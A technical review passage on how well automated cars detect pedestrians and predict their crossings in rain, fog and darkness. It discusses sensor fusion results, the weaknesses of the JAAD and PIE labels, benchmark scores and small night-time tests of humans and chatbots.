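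The score also depends on how high a model's confidence scores tend to be. On the rainy night, GLIP and Grounding DINO had almost the same average precision for the dummy (10.6% and 10.5%), and both drew an acceptable box in 19% of images. But GLIP's average PCD was 10 metres longer, mostly because it assigned higher confidence to similar boxes. That helps if the car uses a fixed confidence cut-off, though an engineer could get much of the same gain by rescaling Grounding DINO's confidence, without improving what it detects.

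### How far these results carry

The SensorRainFall data set has 1,231 images, all from one track. The dummy stood one lane to the side of the car's path and wore a plastic poncho to keep it dry. In pilot tests, the poncho created a "halo" that made the dummy easier to see, so the dummy wore it in every condition. A real pedestrian in a dark, wet coat would probably be harder to detect.

The amount of rain is also unclear. The main text gives 64 mm/h, while the supplement gives 20 and 40 mm/h. The main text cites Cowan and Stowe's *Investigation of ADAS/ADS Sensor and System Response to Rainfall Rate* (2024) for its figure, but that report gives averages of 21 and 40 mm/h.

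Jiang and colleagues used the models without retraining them on rain or darkness. Cowan and Stowe found signs that this makes a large difference. In rain of 40 mm/h, the detection range of their general-purpose cameras fell by at least 60%. A camera with its own driver-assistance software lost only 20% of its range, although it could detect only the car. They suggest that its specialised detection model may explain the difference.

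*FogDrive* tested retraining in simulated fog. A detector trained on clear images had an average precision of 69% in clear air, which fell to 27% when visibility was 50 metres. The same type of detector reached 65% in that fog when it was trained on images that included it. Most of the loss therefore came from gaps in the first detector's training, which are a form of epistemic uncertainty.

Removing fog from the images before detection worked less well. At 50 metres of visibility, the best of three methods, a simple one from 2009, raised the score of the detector trained on clear images to only 44%. A modern neural network produced much more faithful pictures but no better detections, so an image that looks clearer to a person isn't necessarily more useful to a detector.

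These tests covered only vehicles, and the same formula generated the fog for training and testing. Real fog is less predictable. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) points out that many evaluations on real data also use the same types of weather in training and testing. Such evaluations therefore reveal little about how a system would handle weather it wasn't trained on.

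### The shortage of bad-weather data

Retraining for bad weather requires examples of it, but most driving data comes from good weather, as Gurbindo, Brando and colleagues (2025) note in *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix*. Real fog is also hard to study because light and traffic change along with it, and usually nobody has recorded the same scene without fog. A simulation can add fog to a scene and keep everything else the same, but its results depend on assumptions about how the sensors respond.

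| Data set | Conditions | Sensors | Main weakness for pedestrian detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | Varied real driving, 100,000 images | Camera | Few foggy images |
| ACDC | Real fog, rain, snow and night, about 4,000 images | Camera | Fog density not measured |
| Seeing Through Fog | Real fog and snow, about 10,000 km of driving | Ordinary, gated and thermal cameras, lidar, radar | Fog density not controlled |
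| K-Radar | Seven real weather conditions, about 35,000 frames | Camera, lidar, radar | Very few pedestrians in clear weather or rain |
| FogDrive | Three simulated fog densities, about 133,000 frames | Camera, lidar, radar | No labelled pedestrians |
| SensorRainFall | Artificial rain by day and night, 1,231 images | Camera, lidar, radar | One dummy on one track |

### How a car combines its sensors

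Sensor fusion means combining measurements from several sensors into one estimate. In the simplest version, each sensor has its own detector, and a rule combines their outputs. Suppose a camera and a radar make independent errors, and each misses 20% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm 1% of the time. If the car reacts when either sensor detects a pedestrian, it misses only 4% of pedestrians but has about twice as many false alarms as with one sensor alone. If it reacts only when both detect one, it has almost no false alarms but misses 36% of pedestrians.

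The 4% figure assumes that the two sensors fail independently. Suppose instead that in 10% of cases a common cause, such as slush across the front of the car, blinds both. If each sensor still misses 20% overall and their other failures are independent, the car misses about 11%. A third sensor behind the same slush would not reduce this below 10%.

Sensors can also give conflicting distances. A standard way to combine them is to take an average that weights each estimate by 1/σ², where σ is its typical error. Suppose a camera places a person 40 metres away with a typical error of 4 metres, while fog gives the lidar a false echo at 10 metres. If the software still uses the lidar's clear-weather error of 0.1 metres, the combined estimate is almost exactly 10 metres. A well-designed system would detect such a large conflict, but it would then have to determine which sensor was wrong.

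Most recent research systems combine the data earlier, inside a neural network. They place each sensor's data on a shared overhead map of small cells, and the network learns how much to trust each sensor in each cell. The measurements are difficult to line up on this map. *ESAFusion* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that half of the cells with a radar measurement had no lidar point. Of those that fell on pedestrians, 94% had a lidar point in a neighbouring cell. The system therefore checks the surrounding cells for lidar points, giving more weight to those that are close and at a similar height.

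Ma and colleagues also use movement to separate real objects from radar clutter. That should help the car detect someone walking towards it, but not someone waiting at the kerb.

*SAMFusion* (Palladin, Dietze and colleagues, 2025) combines an ordinary camera, a gated camera, lidar and radar. Its network gives lidar more weight near the car and radar more weight further away, and learns from data how quickly to shift between them. For pedestrians 50 to 80 metres away, it beat the next-best method by 17.2 percentage points of average precision in dense fog and 15.6 in heavy snow. This is some of the best evidence that fusion helps detect pedestrians at useful distances, but the system also has an extra type of camera, so the gain may not come from the fusion method alone.

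### What fusion gains on real roads, and when it backfires

K-Radar is a set of camera, lidar and radar recordings that can be used to compare sensor combinations in real weather. *DinoRADE* (Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues, 2026) compiles the following average precision scores for cars, in per cent.

| Sensors (model) | Normal | Fog | Rain | Sleet | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar (Voxel-RCNN) | 81.8 | 48.8 | 47.1 | 46.9 | 37.2 |
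| Camera and lidar (MixedFusion) | 84.5 | 53.3 | 55.3 | 49.6 | 44.9 |
| Radar (RADE-Net) | 66.3 | 82.1 | 57.2 | 69.4 | 68.9 |
| Camera and radar (DinoRADE) | 72.8 | 69.7 | 68.4 | 58.4 | 65.0 |

Camera and lidar were the best pair in normal weather but did much worse in fog and snow, which weaken both sensors. Adding a camera to radar helped in normal weather and rain, but in fog, sleet and heavy snow the combination did worse than radar alone, even though Leitgeb and colleagues designed their network to rely on radar when the images were poor.

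Fog does not improve radar's performance, even though radar scored higher in fog. *RADE-Net* (2026), by the same team, attributes this kind of result to differences between the recordings, such as how far away the labelled objects were. Scores from different weather conditions are therefore hard to compare, and it is safer to compare two sensor types in the same weather.

DinoRADE's scores are almost no use for judging how weather affects pedestrian detection, because the share of pedestrians in its training data varied widely between conditions. Its average precision for pedestrians was 51% in fog, 30% in sleet, 1% in normal weather and zero in rain. Pedestrians made up 24% of the labelled objects in the foggy training data and 28% in sleet, but only 1.6% in normal weather and none in rain. The foggy scenes were also simpler.

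Across all conditions, Leitgeb and colleagues report a pedestrian score of 5.4% for the radar-only RADE-Net and 33.0% for their camera-radar system. For cars, the scores were 56.8% and 71.4%. A larger gain for pedestrians makes sense, since radar's coarse resolution matters more for small objects. But the camera-radar system also used a training method better suited to small objects, so the gain can't all be attributed to the camera.

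A blocked camera is one reason combining sensors can make detection worse. Leitgeb and colleagues estimate that rain, fog, sleet or snow at least partly obscured the camera image in about half of K-Radar's frames, and completely in about 14%. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, sorted the recordings by how much the camera could still see, then added the camera to two existing lidar-radar systems. With clear images, both systems got better at detecting cars. With fully blocked images, adding the camera lowered one system's score from 38.8% to 25.4% and the other's from 59.0% to 55.6%, because the networks had learned to use the camera but not when to ignore it.

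Park and colleagues then trained the network to estimate how reliable each part of the camera image was. They labelled the recordings as clean, partly blocked or fully blocked, and used the clean and fully blocked ones to train it to recognise when camera data matched the lidar and radar data. The network could then reduce the camera's influence in blocked parts of an image. With fully blocked images, the two systems returned to 38.4% and 59.0%, about where they had been without a camera. With partly blocked images, they did better than before. Without these labels, letting the network learn how much influence to give the camera did not help.

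This method assesses only the camera, so the lidar and radar could still cause errors. Even so, adding lidar to an older camera-radar system raised the overall score for cars from 41.5% to 66.4%, and the score in heavy snow from 40.4% to 49.1%.

Production cars also vary in how they handle a degraded sensor. Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025) studied lasting degradation from causes such as road grime and bad repairs in *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, a report for the US road safety regulator. A driver-assistance function might shut down, get worse or carry on as normal, depending on the system's design and its backup sensors. A shutdown is inconvenient, but at least the driver knows about it.

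### Does radar really keep working?

Some popular tests assume that radar works well in bad weather. In *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera*, Yazgan, Hamdard and colleagues (2026) created Adver-City-R, a simulated benchmark with rain and fog. The weather degrades the camera and lidar data, but the team left the radar data unchanged because, they argued, weather barely affects radar and no validated model of its effects was available. Adver-City-R can therefore test how well a system uses unaffected radar data when its other sensors are degraded, but not how well radar itself copes with bad weather.

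The assumption is reasonable for fog, but less so for heavy rain. At 40 mm/h, the benchmark's rate for heavy rain, Cowan and Stowe's radars lost about 20% of their detection range for a car and more for the pedestrian target, probably because it reflects less. A benchmark that ignores this loss will overstate the value of radar in the conditions where a car would depend on it most.

FogDrive also doesn't simulate any effect of fog on radar. In its tests, adding radar to a camera-lidar system improved vehicle detection by only about one percentage point, and the gain was smallest in the densest fog. If radar mainly helped by detecting what fog hides from the other sensors, the gain should have grown as the fog thickened. But the simulated radar faced only forwards and didn't record how strongly each object reflected its signal, so a better one might have helped more.

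There is less evidence on how well sensor fusion works in darkness. Lidar and radar should help at night, but the published K-Radar tables group results by weather, not by light. The clearest nighttime measurements of pedestrian detection cited here come from Virginia and used only a camera.

### Cameras alone, or several kinds of sensor?

Tesla's software drives from camera images, while Waymo combines cameras with lidar and radar. One argument for using only cameras is that people drive mainly by sight. Cameras are also cheap, whereas NREL lists high cost and doubtful long-term reliability among lidar's drawbacks. NREL also found that aligning data from several lidars took manual work. Using only cameras also avoids the need to resolve conflicts between camera and radar data.

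Some evidence supports this view. FogDrive's results suggest that training can recover much of what a camera detector loses in fog, but its fog was simulated. Park and colleagues showed that a poorly integrated extra sensor can make detection worse, though the sensor that did so in their study was the camera. Both studies scored only the detection of vehicles, not pedestrians.

The U.S. Department of Transportation advises combining sensors whose strengths offset one another's weaknesses, since no single type measures shape accurately, recognizes objects, works well in bad weather and costs little. Training can't recover light that never reached a camera, and adding cameras protects against one dirty lens but not against darkness or fog, which affect all of them at once.

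The K-Radar results support this argument for cars, except that adding a camera to lidar helped only slightly in fog, which weakens both sensors. The camera-lidar system scored 53.3% in fog, against 48.8% for lidar alone, while the two systems with radar scored 69.7% and 82.1%. Lidar was still useful alongside radar. When Park and colleagues added it to the older camera-radar system, the score in fog rose from 66.3% to 87.1%. The evidence for pedestrians is weaker, because radar alone detects them poorly and the best result, from Palladin and colleagues, used a gated camera that most cars don't have. None of these studies compared how far away a complete camera-only car and a complete multi-sensor car could detect the same pedestrian in the same bad weather.

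A car with a short detection distance can still be safe if it drives slowly enough. Under the earlier assumptions for a wet road (a half-second delay and braking at 4.5 m/s²), a car that reliably detects people from 12 metres away can stop in time from about 30 km/h. This speed rises to about 45 km/h at 24 metres and about 60 km/h at 40 metres. A camera-only car could therefore be as safe as a better-equipped one by slowing down or not driving in fog, provided it can estimate how far away it can detect people. Extra sensors would then mainly let a car drive faster, and in more kinds of weather, at the same level of risk.

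## Why is it hard to tell whether a pedestrian will cross?

After a car detects someone at the kerb, it has to predict what they will do. Researchers call this crossing-intention prediction, but the term doesn't distinguish between wanting to cross, being about to cross and having crossed. Someone waiting for a gap in traffic wants to cross but may not be about to. The car's planning software mainly needs a prediction of whether the person is about to step out. Recordings don't show this directly, so researchers usually infer it from whether the person crossed.

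Rasouli and Kotseruba (2024), in *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding*, define intention as an unobservable state of mind and a crossing action as the visible event of a pedestrian crossing in front of the car. They note that papers use "intention prediction" and "action prediction" about equally often, but both nearly always mean predicting the action.

### What the labels record

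Most of this research uses two sets of dashcam recordings. *Are They Going to Cross?* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2017) introduced JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving), which has 346 short clips from North America and Europe. *PIE* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues, 2019) introduced Pedestrian Intention Estimation, which has six hours of daytime driving in central Toronto.

PIE has separate labels for whether a pedestrian wanted to cross and whether they did. For each of its 1,842 pedestrians, viewers watched a clip of about three seconds and answered the question "Does this pedestrian want to cross the street?" on a five-point scale. Five people in a laboratory rated every clip, and online viewers added ten ratings for each. By these ratings, 898 pedestrians wanted to cross but did not do so in front of the car, 512 wanted to and did, and 430 neither wanted to nor did. The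 other two crossed even though viewers had judged that they didn't want to.

Even among people who apparently wanted to cross, only 36% crossed in front of the car. Many of the others may have waited for it to pass. Even perfect detection of who wants to cross would therefore not be enough to determine which people the car needs to brake for.

The viewers seem to have agreed closely. Rasouli and colleagues report an intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, of 0.97 in the laboratory and 0.93 online. But these figures describe the reliability of averaged ratings, and averaging cancels out individual disagreements. If r is the reliability of one viewer, the reliability of the average of k viewers is

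R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Solving for r gives about 0.87 for one laboratory viewer and 0.57 for one online viewer. One stranger's judgement of a three-second clip is therefore much less reliable than the published figures suggest.

Rasouli and colleagues classed about 3% of cases as borderline. These included people at the kerb who were looking at a phone or talking to someone, and people near a bus stop who could have been waiting for either the bus or a gap in traffic. The share depends on the cutoffs used. When Rasouli and Kotseruba later divided the rating scale into three equal parts, 220 of 1,834 pedestrians (12%) fell into the middle "unsure" part. Nobody asked the pedestrians what they intended, so even a unanimous rating is an informed guess.

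JAAD's intent labels are weaker because annotators marked bystanders as not intending to cross and everyone else as intending to, and no independent viewers checked these labels. Rasouli and Kotseruba, who helped create the dataset, call the biases obvious and leave the labels out of their own tests. According to *Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction* (2021), the original movement labels in both datasets were only "standing" and "walking", which don't separate someone waiting to cross from someone just standing there.

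The crossing labels are more objective, but they rely on hindsight. The "event" is the frame in which a person starts to cross or, for people who don't cross, usually the last frame in which they are visible. Researchers cut clips to end one to two seconds before this event, but a car on the road has no such marker. Using the last visible frame may also make the test easier, because people who stay on the pavement often leave the picture as the car passes, when they appear large and close to the edge.

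### The cues

Position is the most informative cue in the recordings. *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) tested five models trained on PIE by shuffling one input at a time among similar scenes. Shuffling the box marking the pedestrian's position lowered accuracy by about 9%, compared with 5% for the car's speed, 5% for the image of the person's surroundings and 1% for body posture. Position can still mislead, because someone waiting for a bus may step into the road to look for it and then step back.

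The low value for posture conflicts with several studies that found it very useful. One reason may be that, as Azarmi and colleagues point out, software estimates joint positions poorly when people are distant or partly hidden. A leaning body may be a good cue that current software often can't detect.

Walking speed gives clues to some things a camera can't see directly. Dang (2026), in *Social-Aware Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Coupled Decision-Making and Behavior Planning*, notes that age affects how fast people walk and that hesitation can make their path irregular. People using phones walk more slowly and change direction more often.

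*ESIA* (Wu, Dang and colleagues, 2026) sorts pedestrians by whether their heads face left or right, because people facing the same way often cross together. Its model, also called ESIA, estimates how likely each pair of neighbours is to do the same thing, then finds the most consistent set of predictions for the whole scene. Removing the links between pedestrians lowered the model's scores by about 6% on average. But a turned head alone is ambiguous, because people check the traffic both when they are about to cross and when they have decided to wait.

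Traffic lights help predict whether a pedestrian will cross, except when the car is turning. Azarmi and colleagues found 28 cases in which someone crossed while the car had a green light, and in all of them the car was turning into the road the person was crossing. The five models each recognised between 21% and 46% of these cases.

The last cue is the gap in traffic, measured as the time until the car arrives. In the studies Dang reviews, people generally wait if the gap is under 3 seconds and cross without hesitation if it is over 7. At 50 km/h, this means the choice varies when the car is about 42 to 97 metres away. People who have waited a long time accept shorter gaps.

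Studies disagree about how a car's speed affects people's decisions to cross. Dang cites work in which people crossed more readily in front of faster cars. That makes sense if they judge by distance, because a faster car is further away for the same gap in time. But *Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions Based on Vehicle Trajectories* (2019) cites evidence that people expect fast cars to arrive sooner than they do, which should make them more cautious.

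### From half a second of video to a probability

Current models combine many of these cues. One example is ADAPT, which Rahman, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction*. It uses 16 frames of video, which cover about half a second. Other software has already found and tracked the pedestrian in these frames.

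For each frame, the system prepares four pictures. Two are close-ups of the pedestrian, one in colour and one showing estimated depth. The other two show the whole scene, one with depth and one with areas such as road and pavement labelled. The system also records 41 numbers: the car's speed, four coordinates for the box around the pedestrian and 36 values for the positions of their joints.

An image network converts each picture into an 8-by-8 grid of learned features. ADAPT combines the two close-ups, then the two scene pictures, and adjusts the weight of each pair for each case. A separate network processes the 41 numbers in time order, so it can detect changes such as a slowing car or a box moving towards the road.

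The model now has three summaries for each frame, covering the person, the scene and the motion. It compares them and updates each one using only the two most relevant, to reduce noise. A final network combines the 16 frames and outputs a number p between 0 and 1. If p is at least 0.5, the model classifies the pedestrian as crossing.

That number isn't quite a probability, because the training procedure penalises errors on crossings, the rarer class in PIE, more heavily. If 28% of the training examples are crossings, each one counts about 2.6 times as much as a non-crossing. Unless engineers corrected for the weighting, an ideal model trained this way would output 0.5 for a person whose real chance of crossing was 28%.

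*TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2026) first forecasts the position of the pedestrian's bounding box and the car's speed over the next two seconds. It then uses this forecast and the observed movement to predict whether the pedestrian will cross.

Preparing a model's inputs can take longer than running the model. TrajFusionNet+ runs in 33 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, but takes 197 milliseconds when preparing the scene maps is included. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.7 metres in that time, and another 6.9 metres while the half-second of video the model needs is collected.

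### Recent scores

The two most important measures here are accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, and recall, the share of people who crossed that the model correctly identified as crossing. The results depend heavily on which pedestrians are in the test. The smaller version of the JAAD dataset, JAAD-beh, has 495 people who cross and 191 who don't. The full version, JAAD-all, adds 2,100 people who, according to *TrajFusionNet* (2025), are away from the road and not crossing.

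The table includes two other recent models. *Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction Using Multimodal Fusion Network* (Li and Müller, 2025) presents P-MFNet, which uses images and motion. *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (Li, Zhong and Müller, 2025) presents MFT, which uses labelled facts such as "looking" or "crosswalk present". All the figures are percentages for predictions one to two seconds ahead.

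| Model | JAAD-beh accuracy | JAAD-beh recall | JAAD-all accuracy | JAAD-all recall | PIE accuracy | PIE recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for everyone | 63 | 100 | about 82 | 0 | about 72 | 0 |
| P-MFNet (2025) | 70 | 93 | 89 | 63 | – | – |
| MFT (2025) | 74 | 86 | 93 | 99 | 90 | 81 |
| ESIA (2026) | 73 | 87 | 88 | 85 | 92 | 88 |
| ADAPT (2026) | 74 | 92 | 91 | 78 | 92 | 81 |
| TrajFusionNet+ (2026) | – | – | 89 | 82 | 93 | 88 |

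The first row shows what a program would score if it ignored the pedestrian and always gave the best single answer. That answer is "crossing" on JAAD-beh and "not crossing" on the other two sets. A version of P-MFNet that used only motion data answered "crossing" every time on JAAD-beh and still scored 63%. The first-row scores come from Rasouli and Kotseruba's test counts, which include clips up to three seconds before the event, so they may be slightly off for the table's shorter range.

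JAAD-beh best represents the problem of judging whether someone at the kerb will cross, because nearly everyone in it is near the road. On this dataset, the best models beat the trivial answer by only 11 percentage points. MFT's scores imply that it wrongly predicted that nearly half of the people who stayed put would cross. JAAD-all looks easier largely because it adds many people who were never likely to cross.

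Differences of a percentage point or two in accuracy between models mean little. When Li and colleagues trained the MFT model five times from different random starts, its accuracy typically varied by about half a point on the PIE dataset and by more than a point on the JAAD dataset.

MFT's 99% recall on JAAD-all also calls for caution, because human annotators supplied its information about gaze, gestures and the street. A car would have to estimate these itself and would make mistakes. Missing labels may be a bigger problem. According to PIE's creators, only 686 of JAAD's roughly 2,800 pedestrians have behaviour labels, and the extra 2,100 are all non-crossers. Unless the researchers filled these gaps carefully, a model could identify many non-crossers just from their missing labels. Without the behaviour and street labels, MFT's accuracy on JAAD-all dropped to 76%, below the trivial baseline.

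Models do even worse at judging whether someone *wants* to cross. Rasouli and Kotseruba tested four models on PIE's viewer ratings, with "unsure" as a third possible answer. The models' accuracy ranged from 70% to 76%, while always answering "wants to cross" would have scored 75%. The answers also changed from moment to moment for the same person. When a single inconsistent answer counted as a failure, the best model's accuracy dropped from 76% to 67%.

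### What 93% accuracy would mean on a street

If 280 of 1,000 clips like those in PIE showed a person crossing, TrajFusionNet+ would recognise 246 of those crossings and miss 34, based on its published rates. It would also raise about 40 false alarms. Its accuracy would be 93%, but it would give no warning for roughly one in eight people who crossed.

On a real street, a much smaller share of the people in view may cross in front of the car. If only 50 in 1,000 did, the same error rates would give 44 correct warnings and about 53 false ones. If a planner braked hard for each warning, more than half of its hard braking would be unnecessary. Lowering the 0.5 cut-off would catch more crossings but also produce more false warnings.

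The prediction range leaves little margin for stopping. In the earlier example, a pedestrian reached the car's path one second after their first step, and a car at 50 km/h needed two seconds to stop in the wet. A correct prediction one second before the first step would therefore give the car just enough time to stop.

### Learning from the driver's foot

A human was driving when the recordings were made and saw the pedestrians too. Drivers often slow down for someone they expect to cross, so a model can use the car's speed to infer the driver's prediction.

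Azarmi and colleagues trained a model on the PIE dataset with the car's speed as its only input. Given one pedestrian who crossed and one who didn't, it rated the one who crossed as more likely to cross 83% of the time. They conclude that such a model seems to learn the driver's behaviour instead of the pedestrian's.

Better models depend on the car's speed as well. When Landry and Akhloufi removed speed from TrajFusionNet+, accuracy on PIE fell from 93% to 90% and recall fell from 88% to 76%. Removing the car's motion from MFT lowered its accuracy on PIE from 90% to 83%. Relying on speed is partly legitimate, because a slowing car does encourage people to cross. But drivers also slow down when they expect someone to cross, and the two effects can't be separated in the recordings.

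The most worrying cases are those in which the driver's behaviour gave no hint that a pedestrian would cross. Azarmi and colleagues found 17 people who crossed while the car was accelerating, and each of their five models identified between two and seven of them. The sample is tiny and the models are older than those in the table, but this is when an automated car would most need a warning. If the car has not detected a risk, it will hold its speed, and a model trained on human drivers may use that steady speed as evidence that nobody will cross.

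Azarmi and colleagues suggest replacing the car's speed with the rate at which the distance between car and pedestrian changes. But for someone standing ahead of the car, that rate is almost the same as the car's speed, so it would still reflect the driver's judgement.

### Other cities

The models in the table were trained and tested on recordings from the same dataset. In *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors*, Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues (2022) tested models on a dataset not used to train them and found that they did poorly, however well they had scored on the original dataset.

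Landry and Akhloufi tried an easier test, training one model on PIE and JAAD together and leaving out speed, which JAAD doesn't record as a number. On JAAD-all, TrajFusionNet+ kept its accuracy of 89%, but its recall fell from 82% to 62%. Accuracy alone would not have shown that the share of missed crossings roughly doubled.

The missing speed data explains only part of the decline. On PIE, F1, which combines recall with the share of warnings that are correct, fell from 0.87 to 0.81 without speed data, then to 0.77 with joint training. On JAAD-all, it fell from 0.73 to 0.71 and then to 0.65. An older model did far worse in the joint test and predicted that everyone in JAAD would cross. Both datasets were in the training data, so the joint test doesn't show how well the models would work in a new city.

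These errors come largely from gaps in what the models have learned, so more varied recordings should reduce them. Most of the footage is also from daytime, and the PIE dataset was filmed in dry weather, so these scores show little about how well the models work at night or in rain.

### Each would like the other to yield

Even unlimited data would leave some uncertainty, because pedestrians watch the car and their decision may depend on what it does. *Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions* describes a typical encounter in which a pedestrian looks at the driver and pauses, the driver slows, and the pedestrian then crosses. The pedestrian may not have decided to cross until the driver slowed.

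The table sets this out using game theory, the study of choices that depend on other people's choices. The first number in each cell is the result for the car, and the second is for the pedestrian. The values are illustrative, with small losses for delay and huge ones for a collision.

| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **Car yields** | −2, −2 | −1, 0 |
| **Car keeps going** | 0, −1 | −100, −1,000 |

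Each side does best if the other yields, but if both yield, they waste time waving each other on. Two outcomes are stable: the car goes and the pedestrian waits, or the car yields and the pedestrian crosses. In either case, neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. The table doesn't determine which outcome will happen.

The pedestrian's best choice depends on g, the chance that the car will keep going. Crossing has an expected value of −1,000g, and waiting has −g − 2(1 − g), or g − 2. Crossing is better only if g is below 2/1,001, about 0.2%. Real people take bigger risks, partly because the driver can still brake and they can still step back. Even a small sign of braking can change the decision by moving g below the threshold.

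Dang describes an interaction in which the car moves first and the pedestrian responds. If the car makes it clear that it will go, the pedestrian should wait. But if the car is known to stop for anyone who steps out, the pedestrian can cross every time, and the car will be delayed wherever many people want to cross.

Whether a pedestrian will cross depends partly on what the car does, so the car can't settle on one answer before it has a plan. Suppose someone would cross 90% of the time if the car braked and 10% of the time if it didn't. If human drivers brake in half of such encounters, recordings will show people crossing 50% of the time. A model that learns this figure will be wrong whether the car brakes or not, and more recordings of the same kind won't correct it. The car needs a separate prediction for each action it might take.

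Recordings of careful drivers contain few cases in which the vehicle didn't yield to a pedestrian. One real-traffic dataset that Dang reviews has 325 pedestrian crossings but only 23 such cases.

### Experiments with drivers and pedestrians

Dang used virtual reality to study both drivers and pedestrians. A volunteer in a driving simulator and another in a motion-capture suit met on the same virtual street, and each could see and respond to the other. Dang then trained a classifier on their movements to learn which measurements best predicted their choices.

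The distance to the car and the car's acceleration influenced pedestrians most, while drivers responded mainly to the distance and the pedestrian's walking speed. So each side was responding to movements that the other could change within a second. People may have been bolder in the simulator because nobody could get hurt, and pedestrians may behave differently towards a car that they know has no driver.

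A driverless car also can't make eye contact. Designers have proposed external signals, such as lights or a written message, to show that the car has seen someone or is stopping. These could help when a car and a pedestrian are each waiting for the other to go, but the pedestrian can't tell from one car's message whether the car in the next lane will stop. Dang cites studies in which both drivers and pedestrians relied mainly on movement, and work from the University of Leeds in which slowing down itself acted as a signal, so braking early may communicate more than a display.

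Pedestrians behave differently even when the car's plan is clear. Dang built a simulation in which the car and the pedestrian each reason only a few steps ahead and sometimes make poor choices, while the car keeps updating its estimate of how rational the pedestrian is. Three runs all began with the car at 34 km/h and the pedestrian almost still. In one, the pedestrian stayed put and the car continued at about 31 km/h. In another, the pedestrian walked steadily across while the car braked to 7 km/h. In the third, the pedestrian started to cross, then slowed partway as the car kept moving at 24 km/h.

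## How well can crossing be predicted when the pedestrian is hard to see?

Most crossing predictors were trained on daytime video. *NightSteps* (Takken and You, 2026) found no night-time clips in the PIE dataset and only 3 out of 347 in JAAD. TITAN, another large dataset, has ten hours of daytime driving. FU-PIP has more night-time footage, but its creators never released it.

### A night-time test in six cities

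To help fill this gap, Takken and You filmed an hour of late-evening driving in central Amsterdam and added YouTube videos of night drives in Buenos Aires, Hong Kong, Madrid, New York and Tokyo. Software detected and tracked the pedestrians, and one person labelled 244 of them, of whom 61 crossed and 183 didn't. The labeller left out people who were just walking along the pavement.

For the test, Takken and You chose 115 pedestrians and cut a two-second clip of each. For people who crossed, the clip ended as they started to cross. Five human viewers and two general-purpose AI models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then predicted whether each person would cross.

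| | Accuracy | Crossings recognised (of 32) | False alarms (of 83) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not crossing" | 72% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 60% | 17 | 31 |
| ChatGPT | 79% | 21 | 13 |
| People (average of five) | 88% | 27 | 9 |

Gemini did worse than a program that always answers "not crossing". It predicted a crossing for 53% of the people who crossed and 37% of those who didn't. With so few clips, that difference could be due to chance. ChatGPT separated the two groups better (66% and 16%), but it got only eight more clips right than that program.

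These scores are weak evidence about the software in a car. Neither chatbot was designed for this task, and newer versions of both are now available. Takken and You didn't test any of the specialised models trained on PIE or JAAD.

The human result is more informative because it shows that two seconds of night-time dashcam video can be enough to predict most crossings. But the task was easier than the usual daytime one because the clips ran up to the first step. Daytime tests stop one to two seconds earlier, when the person may not have started to move.

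There was also no matching daytime test, so the results don't show whether, or by how much, darkness made the task harder for the five viewers. Takken and You kept only footage in which pedestrians were clearly visible, and the software had to detect a person before anyone could label them. As a result, the test leaves out the people who are hardest to see at night.

Some of the errors had little to do with darkness. In Buenos Aires, a fairly well-lit person hurried out from behind a large object and stopped at the last moment. All five viewers wrongly predicted a crossing, while both chatbots were right. In Madrid, someone stood still until the traffic light turned green and then crossed. Everyone got this wrong because the clip didn't show the light.

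In other clips, the lighting did matter. A dimly lit pedestrian in New York passed behind a lamppost, and the detector briefly lost them. Gemini missed this crossing, but all five viewers predicted it. A dimly lit person in Tokyo was easy to see against a bright shop window, and everyone answered correctly. Glare from New York's billboards hid some pedestrians, so bright surroundings don't always help. Contrast with the background may matter more than the overall brightness of the street.

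### Why accuracy can rise in the dark

An earlier study, *WatchPed* (Abbasi, Imran and colleagues, 2022), shows that accuracy can be misleading at night. It recorded 255 clips of a car approaching pedestrians in Memphis, Tennessee, and used some of them to test an existing model that relied mainly on camera images.

| Conditions | Accuracy | Recall (share of crossings recognised) |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 50% | 46% |
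| Cloudy | 59% | 42% |
| Rainy | 69% | 65% |
| Night | 62% | 37% |

The model was more accurate at night than in sunshine, although it recognised fewer crossings. Abbasi and colleagues found that it often made no prediction at night because the pedestrian was barely visible. They counted these cases as "not crossing", which was correct for pedestrians who did not cross. Almost half of the model's crossing predictions in sunshine were false alarms, compared with none at night.

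Under the same scoring, a system with its camera covered would get 72% on the NightSteps clips, more than Gemini. Recall reveals this problem, and counting "no prediction" separately from "not crossing" would also help.

Recall was highest in rain, but the table doesn't establish that rain makes crossings easier to predict. Abbasi and colleagues tested the model on about 51 clips, a random fifth of their set, so each condition had few examples. The pedestrians may also have been closer to the car in the rainy clips, and the model recognised far more crossings at close range. It recognised 90% at about 20 metres, 30% between 20 and 70 metres, and none beyond that. A car travelling at 50 km/h on a wet road needs about 28 metres to stop, so it would have to predict a crossing from at least that far away, where the model missed most of them.

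Abbasi and colleagues' own model, also called WatchPed, adds motion data from the pedestrian's smartwatch. Its recall was 68% both in sunshine and at night. Darkness doesn't affect a watch's motion sensors, but this approach protects only people who wear a suitable device and share its data with passing cars.

### The same city by day and by night

*Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (Bokkasam, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2025) provides a better comparison of day and night. Its Indian dataset has more than 5,000 pedestrians in dense traffic, often on roads without signals or marked crossings. The researchers tested existing models on the usual task of predicting a crossing one to two seconds ahead.

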